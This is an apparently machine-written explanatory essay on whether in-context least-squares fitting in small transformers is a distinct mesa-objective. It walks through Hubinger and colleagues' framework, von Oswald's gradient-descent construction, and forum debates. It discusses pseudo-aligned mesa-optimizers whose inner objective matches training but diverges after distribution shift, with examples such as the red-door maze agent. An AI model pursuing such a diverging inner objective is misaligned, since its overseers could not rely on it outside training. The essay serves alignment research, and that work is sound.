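# Whether an in-context least-squares objective counts as a distinct mesa-objective

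## The training loss and the loss inside the forward pass

In AI alignment research, mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that itself performs optimization. Training is already an optimization process, in which an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss function that its designers chose. If the trained network also runs an optimization procedure each time it receives an input, the objective of that inner procedure is called the mesa-objective, and it may or may not match the training loss.

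One much-discussed candidate comes from small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers train these small networks on prompts that each contain a list of inputs with their targets, followed by an input whose target is missing. The network's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, yet its predictions improve as the list gets longer. This improvement is called in-context learning. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, that such a network makes its predictions as if it were fitting a linear model to the examples by least squares, meaning that it looks for the linear model with the smallest sum of squared errors. (In 2023 they made a similar case for small models trained on sequence prediction.)

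There seem to be two losses. The first is the one researchers used to train the network. The second is the squared error on the examples in a single prompt, which the network appears to reduce during its forward pass (the computation from input to output). Some researchers call the second loss a mesa-objective. Others object that it is only the training loss applied to the prompt, so it could never diverge from what the network was trained for. This dispute is hard to judge without writing out both losses.

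### Optimizers, base objectives and mesa-objectives

The vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This condition concerns internal structure, so good results alone don't satisfy it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude ordinary image classifiers, which training optimized for low error but which in general optimize nothing themselves. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best one would be an optimizer.

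When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the training algorithm is called the base optimizer and the network is called the mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the criterion the base optimizer uses to select among possible networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select among possible outputs. By definition, then, the two objectives rank different kinds of things.

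Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective, which is the objective "actively being used" in the system's own optimization, from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from watching the system act. Every system has a behavioral objective, including the bottle cap, even if that objective is only to do whatever the system does. A match between the regression networks' predictions and those of least squares therefore doesn't show that least squares is their mesa-objective, because it might only be their behavioral objective.

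The definition of a mesa-objective doesn't require it to differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if the two objectives agree across distributions, including on data the network wasn't trained on. They call it pseudo-aligned if the objectives agree on the training data but not on all the data it might later receive.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. A different objective, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red, produces the same scores in all the training mazes. The two objectives can produce different scores in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors. An agent that heads for the door there is robustly aligned, and one that heads for a red object is pseudo-aligned.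 If both agents work by searching over routes, both have mesa-objectives, including the robustly aligned one.

Calling the in-context loss a "distinct" mesa-objective might mean that the network uses its own criterion, which has a separate role from the training loss, or that this criterion could differ from the training loss on some data. By the 2019 definitions, the first claim can be true even if the second is false.

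### The regression task and the base objective

In-context linear regression is a deliberately simple task. For each prompt, the experimenter draws a new weight vector $w_*$ with $d$ entries from a fixed distribution, typically a Gaussian centred on zero. They then draw input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, also with $d$ entries, and compute a target $y_i = w_*^\top x_i$ for each, sometimes adding noise. The prompt $P$ consists of the $n$ input-target pairs and one further input, the query $x_q$. The network has to output the target for $x_q$ without being given $w_*$.

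Write $f_\theta(P)$ for the network's prediction, where $\theta$ stands for all of its weights. The base objective, without noise, is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w_*}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\,x_q}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_\theta(P) - w_*^\top x_q\right)^2\right].$$

The training loss is half the squared error on the query, averaged over every task and prompt the experimenter might draw. Training searches for a $\theta$ that makes this average small. The hidden vector changes each time, so a network can't do well by memorizing a task. It needs a procedure that uses the pairs in each prompt to work out how inputs relate to targets.

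Transformers do find such a procedure. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained one on linear functions with 20-dimensional inputs and compared it with least squares. With 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine $w_*$, least squares makes no error, and the transformer's squared error divided by the dimension was 0.02. With 40 examples, it was 0.0006. The inputs alone of a 40-example prompt occupy an 800-dimensional space, so the network had almost certainly never seen anything close to a given test prompt. This is good evidence that the transformer learned a general procedure, but it doesn't show which one.

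The regression model also "deliberately removes language semantics", as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Its training differs from a language model's too. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, call a loss of the form $L(\theta)$ an in-context-learning objective, because it trains the network directly on the kind of prompt used later to test it. Developers train language models to predict the next word of natural text, and in-context learning is a by-product.

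### The in-context loss

The second loss belongs to one prompt. Take a small linear model that predicts $w^\top x$ for an input $x$, and measure its error on the examples:

$$\ell_P(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right)^2.$$

The variable in $\ell_P$ is $w$, a list of $d$ numbers that can take a new value for every prompt. The variable in $L$ is $\theta$, the weights of the whole network, which training fixes once for all prompts. $L$ is also an average over tasks, whereas $\ell_P$ depends only on the few pairs in the prompt. The query appears only in $L$, because the prompt leaves out the query's target and no computation inside the forward pass could measure the error on it.

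A low $\ell_P$ helps with the query because the same $w_*$ produced the examples and the missing target. Without noise, and with at least $d$ linearly independent inputs, the minimiser of $\ell_P$ is $w_*$, so the prediction is exact. With fewer examples than dimensions, many vectors $w$ bring $\ell_P$ to zero but give different predictions for the query, and the one a fitting procedure reaches depends on its starting point and update rule.

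A one-dimensional case is enough to see gradient descent at work on this loss. Let the examples be (1, 2) and (2, 4), with the query 3. The rule behind the examples is "double the input", so the right answer is 6. The in-context loss is

$$\ell_P(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2-w)^2 + (4-2w)^2\right] = \tfrac{5}{2}(2-w)^2.$$

At $w = 0$ the loss is 10 and its gradient is $-(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = -10$. Gradient descent subtracts the step size times the gradient from $w$. A step size of 0.1 therefore gives $w = 1$, which predicts 3 for the query and cuts the loss to 2.5. A step size of 0.2 gives $w = 2$, which predicts 6 and brings the loss to zero. A step size of 0.4 overshoots to $w = 4$, where the loss is 10 again. The result of a single step thus depends on the step size, which someone or something has to set.

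### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single layer of a simplified transformer can carry out this step. In an attention layer, fixed matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each token (each item of the prompt) into three vectors, called its query, key and value. The query vector is unrelated to the query input $x_q$. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key vector of each token it attends to, then sums the value vectors, weighted by those dot products. Ordinary transformers first apply a softmax, which turns the dot products into positive weights that sum to one, but linear self-attention omits it.

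The construction puts each example into one token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. If the linear model starts at $w_0$, the query token is $e_q = (x_q, -w_0^\top x_q)$, which is just $(x_q, 0)$ for a start at zero. The layer then updates any token $e_j$ by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} (W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j).$$

Now choose the matrices as follows.

1. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input part of a token and erase the target part. The dot product of a key and a query is then $x_i^\top x_j$, which measures how far two inputs point the same way.
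2. $W_V$ turns an example into $(0,\; w_0^\top x_i - y_i)$, which is the starting model's prediction minus the target.
3. The layer multiplies the two, sums over the examples, scales the sum by $\eta$ and adds it to the token.

To see that this is a gradient step, differentiate the in-context loss. A step of size $\eta$ from $w_0$ changes the linear model by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_0^\top x_i - y_i\right)x_i,$$

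so its prediction for an input $x_j$ changes by

$$\Delta w^\top x_j = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_0^\top x_i - y_i\right)\left(x_i^\top x_j\right).$$

The first bracket is the value and the second is the key-query product. The layer adds the negative of this quantity to the token's target slot. The query token becomes $(x_q,\, -(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_q)$, and flipping the sign of its last entry gives the updated linear model's prediction.

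With the numbers from before, the tokens are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0), and $w_0 = 0$. The query input 3 has dot products 3 and 6 with the two example inputs, whose values are $-2$ and $-4$. Weighting the values by the dot products gives $3\cdot(-2) + 6\cdot(-4) = -30$, so at $\eta = 0.1$ the layer adds $-3$. The query token becomes (3, −3), and negating its second entry gives a prediction of 3, the same as for $w = 1$. At $\eta = 0.2$ the layer adds $-6$ and the prediction is 6.

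The example tokens change as well. At $\eta = 0.1$ they become (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the second entry is now the part of each target that the model $w = 1$ leaves unexplained. A second layer with the same matrices therefore continues where the first one stopped. It adds $-1.5$ to the query token and brings the prediction to 4.5, the same as a second gradient step, which gives $w = 1.5$. Each further layer halves the remaining gap to 6. The network never stores $w$ explicitly and only updates the data. *Gradient Descent in Activation Space: A Tale of Two Papers*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies this rearrangement as the paper's core trick, since transformer layers already update a running representation of each token.

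The step size is a weakness of the construction when prompts vary in length. Shen and colleagues write the construction with the average error in place of the sum, which makes the scaling factor $\eta/N$ for $N$ examples. They object that nothing explains how a trained network would arrive at a factor that has to change with the number of examples (and that goes to infinity when there are none). Using the sum removes the division, but the right step size still depends on the examples. If a third example, (3, 6), is added to the prompt above, the step of 0.2 that was exactly right for two examples gives $w = 5.6$ and a prediction of 16.8. A fixed step is enough for networks that only ever see prompts of one length. The starting point is a similar restriction. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier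 work established the link mainly for tasks drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero and for gradient descent that starts at zero.

It is also unclear whether such a layer is an optimizer in the 2019 sense. It compares no candidates. It computes the gradient of the squared error $\ell_P$ but never the error itself, and its fixed matrices tie it to squared error, so no prompt could make it descend another loss. On a strict reading, the loss is probably not "explicitly represented". With one layer and a start at zero, the whole computation can even be described without mentioning optimization, since the prediction is $\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$, a sum of the targets weighted by each input's similarity to the query. Gradient descent is a more useful description when there are several layers, because each then acts on the errors left by the previous one. Calling the in-context loss a mesa-objective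 relies on a looser reading, on which repeated steps down a fixed loss count as search.

### Whether trained networks match the construction

Suitable matrices exist, but training may not find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on in-context regression and compared the result with one step of gradient descent.

The two reached the same loss. As the LessWrong essay points out, this is weak evidence by itself, because two models can have the same loss and even make the same predictions while running different algorithms.

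A sharper comparison uses sensitivities, the derivatives of a model's prediction with respect to the query input. For a linear model $w^\top x_q$ the sensitivity is $w$ itself, so this derivative shows which linear model a network is in effect applying to a prompt, even though the network stores no such model. The cosine similarity between the trained layer's sensitivity and that of the gradient step rose to 1 during training. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, but their lengths can differ. In the one-dimensional example, $w = 1$ and $w = 2$ have a cosine similarity of 1 but predict 3 and 6. The matching losses rule out such a difference, so the two measurements are much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

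The paper also averages the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for rescalings that leave the computation unchanged, and the resulting layer performs as well as either original. Averaging two networks that solve a task in unrelated ways would normally produce one that performs badly, so this suggests that training had arrived at essentially the constructed matrices. The essay also reports that applying the trained layer repeatedly produces the same loss curve as repeated gradient descent. Its author accepts the one-layer result, despite being sceptical of much else in the paper. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (Ahn et al., 2023) supports that result with a proof that the best possible single layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the step differently in different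 directions.

In linear attention models with more than one layer, von Oswald and colleagues found a looser match to plain gradient descent, with cosine similarity staying below 1. A variant they named GD++ fit better. In GD++, each layer also transforms the inputs $x_i$ to even out the curvature of the loss. This is useful because a network can take only as many steps as it has layers. If the loss is ten times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, a step size that removes the whole error in the steep direction removes only a tenth of the error in the flat one, so plain gradient descent needs many steps.

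With GD++ the cosine similarity reached 1. The essay's author is uneasy about this, because GD++ adds constants that the researchers could adjust until the curves agreed, and also asks why the variant should appear in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. This follows from the algebra, since only a later layer can use transformed inputs and a one-layer model has no later layer. The worry about the constants stands, but it bears more on which algorithm the network runs than on which loss the algorithm reduces, since gradient descent and GD++ both work on the same squared error. Other researchers have proposed different algorithms. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) summarizes evidence from Fu and colleagues (2024) that transformers behave more like Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss directly and converges much faster. The review *High-Dimensional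 Statistics* (2026) still describes the idea of one gradient step per layer as debated.

Adding a transformer's nonlinear parts loosens the match further. In models that combined linear attention with ordinary feed-forward layers, the cosine similarity did not approach 1. It also fell short of 1 with softmax attention, although it came close in one case. The essay's author argues that because the similarity is not exactly 1, these networks are not doing gradient descent. They are indeed not exactly equivalent to gradient descent, but the conclusion is a bit harsh, because a cosine close to 1 still means that the network applies nearly the same linear model to the prompt as gradient descent would. In 2022, then, von Oswald and colleagues had a tight result for one linear layer on a toy task and an approximate one for networks somewhat closer to those in use.

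Researchers disagree about how far any of this applies to language models. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning in the language model LLaMA-7B with gradient-descent training on the same examples. They found that the order of the examples affected in-context learning far more, and that the two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Later studies have mostly found differences too. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) report in *IA2* that the two methods produce distinct patterns of internal activity in newer models. Narnoli and Surdeanu report that three language models classify text slightly more like a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than like a classifier trained by gradient descent.

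## The objection that the in-context loss is the training loss again

Von Oswald and colleagues argue that each layer of their small regression networks takes a step of gradient descent on the squared error over the prompt's examples. Even if they are right, the network may not have an objective of its own. Researchers trained it to make small squared errors, and it does so by reducing squared errors. On this view, the term "mesa-objective" makes a routine result sound ominous, because the in-context loss is just the training loss applied to one prompt at a time.

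This argument has no standard statement. The version below combines remarks from several forum threads, and some of the people who made them would reject its conclusion.

1. The inner loss is squared error on the prompt's examples.
2. Those examples come from the same process that produces the targets on which training scores the network.
3. Lowering the error on the examples therefore lowers the error that training scores.
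4. The network has no other criterion.

If all four are true, the argument goes, nothing inside the network could diverge from the base objective.

The evidence for premise 1 is good for linear attention but limited for language models. Premise 2 is true by construction in the regression task, where one hidden vector $w_*$ generates both the example targets and the missing target. Sequence prediction fits premise 2 even better, because the network has to predict each item from the items before it, so the training loss also includes the error on nearly every item in the prompt.

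Premise 2 is weaker for language models. As Shen and colleagues stress, developers do not train these models explicitly for in-context learning. A user can give a language model ten film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, and the process behind the training text might never have produced such examples.

The "therefore" in premise 3 needs a more careful mathematical argument, because a model can fit a few noisy examples perfectly and still predict the next one badly. Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it is a claim that something is absent. It is plausible for a single linear layer, whose trained weights match the constructed ones and leave little room for anything else, but researchers have no reliable way to check it for a large network.

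### The 2022 discussion

Much of the material for this objection comes from LessWrong, where LawrenceC summarized von Oswald's paper in a 2022 post titled *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. A commenter called davidad described the result as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter agreed that this was technically true but thought it missed most of what makes optimizers worrying. The usual worries, such as that a system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, concern functions that score outputs by their consequences in the world, which a function like $(x^2-2)^2$ does not do.

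LawrenceC replied that the 2019 definition of an optimizer has no such condition, and that adding one would disqualify the gradient descent that trains neural networks. LawrenceC added in parentheses that the inner process, gradient descent on squared error, is very similar to the outer loop that adjusts the network's weights. This is probably the closest anyone in the thread came to the first three premises, but LawrenceC meant it as support for calling the network a mesa-optimizer.

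A commenter called nostalgebraist made a different objection, which was that the constructed layer can only take steps to reduce squared error. According to LawrenceC's post, nostalgebraist found it vacuous to call such a layer an optimizer, because any program maximizes some function, even if that function is just defined to be highest when the program does what it does.

Nostalgebraist doubts that the network contains an optimizer, whereas the four premises presuppose one and are meant to show only that its goal isn't new. The two objections are hard to hold together, because if nothing in the network optimizes, there is no inner loss to identify with the training loss. But the same comment also supports identifying the two losses. Nostalgebraist allowed that the results could bear on language models if one assumes a fixed inner objective, and suggested that this objective might be the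 language-modelling loss itself. The network would then take gradient steps on its own next-word prediction error over the text in its context.

In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald similarly hypothesized that next-token prediction is itself a gradient-based mesa-optimizer inside the transformer, and that this optimizer can be repurposed for in-context learning. If he is right, premise 1 would have a counterpart in language models, with next-token error in place of squared error. Repurposing is in slight tension with the rest of the objection, though, because training need not have scored every later use of the optimizer.

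Premise 4 draws on another comment from the thread, which described the inner optimizers as fitting an internal representation to the data in the prompt rather than pursuing consequences. The commenter concluded that the result undercuts the claim that training would never favour an internal optimization algorithm, but not the argument that training favours optimizers with purely epistemic goals, such as accurate prediction, over optimizers that pursue outcomes. This is a good reason to think the regression networks are harmless, but it gives little reason to treat their two losses as the same, because two forecasters can each care only about accuracy and still weigh their errors differently.

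Other writers assume that the inner objective would be new. In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine describes what a GPT model would have to do to learn by gradient descent from a list of countries and their capitals. It would build a small model and a loss function from the listed examples, use its layers to train the small model on that loss, run the trained model on the last question, and turn the answer back into text. Blaine doubts that GPT models do this, but says that a model that did would be a very clear example of a mesa-optimizer, since it would optimize "an objective other than the training objective".

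A separate LessWrong post, on the different meanings of "in-context learning", gives the same description. Some models might only recognize a task they already know, or combine known pieces into a new task. Others might search over implicit parameters to optimize some function, which the post specifies is not the model's own loss.

Neither post argues for the difference between $\ell_P$ and $L$. In one sense they clearly differ, because they are functions of different variables. Someone who makes the objection can accept this, since two different functions can still favour the same predictions on every prompt. Blaine's example gives some reason to expect a larger difference in language models. "What is the capital of Germany?" could be followed by "Berlin", another quiz question or a joke, and the model has to infer from the earlier examples which kind of continuation counts as correct. A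 large part of its task is therefore choosing the inner loss, and it could choose badly. A regression network doesn't have to make this choice, because its question is always the same.

### The 2020 dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers debated a version of this objection before the regression experiments. In 2020 Adam Scholl wrote on LessWrong about a 2018 paper by Matt Botvinick's group and an interview with Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. The group had trained a recurrent network, whose memory carries over from step to step, on a series of related tasks. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase a numerical reward. One kind of task was the two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities.

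The network received its past actions and rewards as inputs. After the researchers froze its weights, it still improved at each new task with experience, so the improvement had to come from changes in its activity. Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had already described this kind of work as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

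Rohin Shah replied that this was basic reinforcement-learning theory. An agent that doesn't know which of two levers gives more reward has to try both and then stick with the better one, so any good policy depends on what the agent has observed. Shah compared this to a Pong-playing network that responds to the ball's position. Another commenter made the same point about the reward input, which is just another part of the observed state to the policy. Shah accepted the description of the network as containing a separate learning algorithm, but thought "conditioning on observations" was an equally reasonable one. Shah also thought the result should not have surprised anyone and was almost no evidence that the weights encoded a search algorithm.

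In a post from the same year, Abram Demski used the weather to illustrate how ordinary conditioning can look like learning. If rain always lasts two days, a predictor can learn that fact. If the pattern keeps changing, so that rainy days alternate with sunny ones for a while and then come in long streaks, a good predictor has to infer the current pattern from recent days. With enough variety in the patterns, the predictor starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm, although it may contain nothing more than a very good model of the weather.

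Shah's point applies only partly to the regression task. Any network with a low base loss has to condition on the examples in the prompt, so improvement over a prompt is not evidence of an inner objective. But while much of the 2020 argument rested on performance, von Oswald and colleagues also compared a trained layer's weights with those of a specific algorithm, which is evidence about the network's internals, at least for one linear layer.

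Scholl also asked whether the two learning algorithms could diverge, and cited a bandit task whose payoffs alternated between stable and volatile periods. The frozen network learned faster in the volatile periods, as people do, and by the end of the task its learning rate was very different from that of the algorithm that trained it. But two algorithms can learn at different speeds and still optimize for the same reward, so this difference does not show that their objectives are distinct.

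Demski came closer to describing a distinct mesa-objective. He offered two possible reasons why reinforcement learning would produce a second reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the network. The outer algorithm might learn too slowly or adapt badly to the situation, and an inner algorithm with a better learning rate would make up for this. Or the outer algorithm's rewards might be sparse, and the inner algorithm could use its own reward function to get faster feedback. For example, a chess-playing network might reward itself for capturing pieces long before the game ends, and would then have a criterion that could favor moves that don't help it win.

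Demski thought the learning-rate explanation more likely and had no experiment in which a network had learned its own reward function. The suggestion that a network might learn one still matters for premise 4, because such a network would receive the training reward as an input and optimize something else. It applies less well to in-context regression, where every example comes with its target, so feedback is plentiful and a learned substitute for it would help the network little.

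### Agreement would show alignment

Even if all four premises were true, the network could still have a mesa-objective, and a robustly aligned one. One LessWrong commenter complains that people often say "mesa-optimizers" when they mean "misaligned mesa-optimizers", and then describe mesa-optimizers in general as hypothetical. It is easy to make the same mistake with this objection, which, if it succeeds, is good news about regression networks but doesn't show that they lack an inner objective. The dispute is better understood as being about whether the inner objective is distinct, in the sense that it could disagree with the base objective on some data.

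The premises are also too weak to settle that, because premises 2 and 3 concern only prompts from the training process, while the conclusion concerns any prompt. The same reasoning would imply that the maze agent that learned to head for red things has no distinct mesa-objective. Reaching red things earns reward in the training mazes, and the agent has no other criterion, yet it goes to the wrong place when the doors are blue.

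Someone who makes the objection could reply that the cases differ, because being red and being a door are different properties, whereas both losses measure squared error. This is a fair reply, but two losses can share a formula without sharing an objective.

### A prompt's loss and the rule that produces it

Squared error defines a particular loss only once the data are given. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the in-context loss is lowest at $w = 2$. If the same network, with the same weights, receives the examples (1, −2) and (2, −4), the in-context loss becomes $\tfrac{5}{2}(2+w)^2$, which is lowest at $w = -2$. The best model for the first prompt has a loss of 40 on the second. If the mesa-objective is the loss for one prompt, the network gets a new mesa-objective with every prompt, and whoever writes the prompt has a large influence on what it is.

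The rule that turns a prompt into a loss stays the same from prompt to prompt. In von Oswald's constructed layer, the weight matrices determine this rule, which is to sum the squared errors on the pairs in the prompt.

Suppose a different network minimizes the sum of absolute errors. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) it also arrives at $w = 2$, and it agrees with least squares on every noise-free prompt with enough examples to determine $w$. If all the training prompts were of this kind, both networks would have a perfect score. But no value of $w$ fits the examples (1, 2) and (2, 2) exactly. Squared error is lowest at $w = 1.2$ and absolute error at $w = 1$, so for the query 3 one network predicts 3.6 and the other predicts 3.

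Hubinger and colleagues give an example with the same structure. In their training environment, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses behaves identically to one that maximizes light. The ten-second delay contains enough information to tell whether the button press or the light earns the reward, but training can't use this information to choose between the agents because it selects them only by their behavior.

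Premises 1 and 2 are about the loss for a single prompt. They don't specify how the rule behaves on unfamiliar prompts, and whether the network could diverge from its base objective depends on that behaviour.

The distinction also clarifies nostalgebraist's complaint. A new prompt can redirect the regression network from 2 to −2, so the network is retargetable in its data, but no prompt can redirect it from squared error to absolute error. LawrenceC, who found it sensible to require that an optimizer be retargetable, asked about a circuit that a prompt could switch between three measures of error, and about one that an internal parameter could switch. The first circuit would still have a fixed rule, but a more general one that uses part of the prompt to choose the measure and the rest as data. Changing the parameter in the second circuit would change the rule, because the parameter is one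 of the network's own weights.

Which of the two do Hubinger and colleagues have in mind? They write that a mesa-optimizer's objective is "determined entirely by its internal workings". Taken alone, the phrase could cover either, since a network's internal workings include activations that depend on the prompt. Their formula for an ideal mesa-optimizer is more specific:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right).$$

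Here $\pi$ is a policy, which gives an output for every input the network might receive, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ depends on the weights and ranks whole policies. It does not refer to any single input, and the expectation presumably averages over the situations the network might meet. A rule that covers every prompt therefore fits this formula much better than the loss for one prompt.

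Hubinger and colleagues' discussion of how a network can acquire information about its base objective also favours the rule. The network can get this information from training, which builds it into the weights, or from its input. They say that information from the input does not become part of the mesa-objective. Information built in by training may not either, since they allow that it could form part of a prior over tasks. By analogy, the examples in a prompt are data for the network to work on, and what the weights do with them determines its objective.

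They allow for one mixed case, in which training changes a network's objective so that it "points to" information the network has picked up elsewhere. The objective "fit whatever examples the prompt contains" has a similar form, although those examples carry information about a task and not directly about the base objective. The weights still determine the pointer, and the prompt supplies only the information it points to.

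A commenter in a later LessWrong thread used the same reading to argue that GPT-4 is not a mesa-optimizer. The commenter took the 2019 framework to apply to optimization algorithms with a fixed objective, which GPT-4 lacks because it optimizes more or less whatever it is prompted to. If the only candidate for a fixed objective were the loss on each prompt, the regression network would not qualify either. It can qualify because it measures error the same way on every prompt.

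If the mesa-objective is the rule that produces a loss from each prompt, then $\ell_P$ for one prompt should not be compared with $L$ for all prompts. The base objective also determines an expected loss for each prompt, which is the expected error on the next query given that prompt and the training distribution. This per-prompt loss should be compared with the loss that the network's rule produces from the same prompt.

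## What it takes for two objectives to be the same

Whether the network's inner loss is distinct from the per-prompt expected loss depends on what counts as "the same". Two losses can match in at least four ways.

- They can have the same formula, such as a sum of squared errors.
- They can give the same ranking, with all candidates in the same order from best to worst.
- They can have the same minimiser on the training distribution. One candidate then gives both losses their lowest value on prompts like those in training.
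- They can have the same minimiser after a distribution shift, when the data no longer resemble the training data.

Doubling a loss or adding a constant to it changes the formula but not the loss's ranking of the candidates, so the calculations below omit the factor of ½ unless noted. Two objectives with the same formula can differ in both ranking and minimiser, since squared error can have a different minimiser on every prompt. Losses that rank all candidates the same way have the same minimiser, but losses with the same minimiser can rank the other candidates differently.

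The objection that the inner loss could never diverge from the training loss holds only if the two losses have the same minimiser after a distribution shift, because a pseudo-aligned objective can also agree with the training loss on the training distribution. How the two losses rank other candidates matters less if the network fully minimises its inner loss. It can matter if the network has too few layers to reach the minimiser, because the two losses may rank the candidates it can reach differently.

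### From network weights to a single prompt

None of these comparisons applies directly to the in-context loss $\ell_P$ and the base objective $L$, because $\ell_P$ is a function of a vector $w$, while $L$ is a function of the network's weights $\theta$. A vector such as $w = (2, 0, \dots, 0)$ is not a setting of $\theta$, so $L$ is not defined at $w$.

The two losses can meet at the network's prediction. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, split the training loss into an average over prompts and, within each prompt, an average over the tasks that could have produced it. Writing $y_q$ for the query's target, this gives

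$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_q - f_\theta(P))^2 \,\big|\, P\big]\Big].$$

If the network is flexible enough to choose its prediction for each prompt separately, it minimises $L$ by minimising the inner expectation on every prompt. For squared error, the best single guess at an uncertain quantity is its mean. The best prediction is therefore the average of the possible targets, weighted by how probable each is given the examples. Panwar and colleagues call this the posterior mean estimator. ("Posterior" refers to probabilities after seeing the data, as opposed to the prior.)

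Not every network meets the flexibility condition. For example, a single attention layer with one fixed step size can't tune its prediction to each prompt, so training has to trade off errors across prompts. An ideal network would predict the posterior mean, but how close trained networks come to it is an empirical question.

One more step puts both losses in terms of $w$. Suppose the network in effect fits a linear model $w$ to the examples and applies it to whatever query comes next. Its expected error, averaged over queries as well as tasks, is

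$$L_P(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y_q - w^\top x_q)^2 \,\big|\, \text{examples in } P\big].$$

This is the per-prompt expected loss. Restricting attention to linear models does not raise its minimum here. Every possible task is linear, and an average of linear functions is linear, so the posterior mean estimator is too.

### The two losses for Gaussian tasks

Both losses have simple formulas when the tasks and the noise are Gaussian. Let each entry of the hidden vector $w_*$ have mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and let every target, including the query's, contain independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Collect the example inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their targets in a vector $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task given the examples is proportional to the probability of the examples under that task, times the prior probability of the task:

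$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ gives, apart from a constant,

$$r_P(w) = \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

This is the ridge regression loss, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is strong when the targets are noisy or when most tasks have small weights, because a large target is then more likely to be partly noise. The vector that minimises $r_P$ is the most probable task. A Gaussian is most probable at its mean, so this vector is also the posterior mean,

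$$m = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) writes the full posterior as a Gaussian centered on the ridge solution. In this report's notation, its covariance is $S = \sigma^2(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the task.

To get the per-prompt expected loss, split the error on the query into three parts:

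$$y_q - w^\top x_q = (m - w)^\top x_q + (w_* - m)^\top x_q + \varepsilon_q.$$

The first part comes from using $w$ instead of the posterior mean, the second from not knowing the task exactly, and the third from noise. The cross terms average to zero when the expression is squared. With $C = \mathbb{E}[x_q x_q^\top]$, which describes how large the queries tend to be in each direction, the two losses become

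$$r_P(w) = (w - m)^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)(w - m) + \text{constant},$$

$$L_P(w) = (w - m)^\top C\,(w - m) + \operatorname{tr}(CS) + \sigma^2.$$

Only the first term of each loss depends on $w$. Both losses are quadratic in $w$ and minimized at $m$, but their curvatures differ. The curvature of the ridge loss depends on the inputs in the prompt, while the curvature of $L_P$ depends on the distribution of queries. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the ridge loss's curvature matrix, up to a factor of two, and notes that it is positive definite whenever $\lambda > 0$, so the ridge loss has only one minimum.

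Changing the distribution of queries therefore changes the shape of $L_P$ but not its minimiser, as long as the queries cover every direction. *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression and connections* (2022) makes the related point that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in both the coefficients and the predicted responses.

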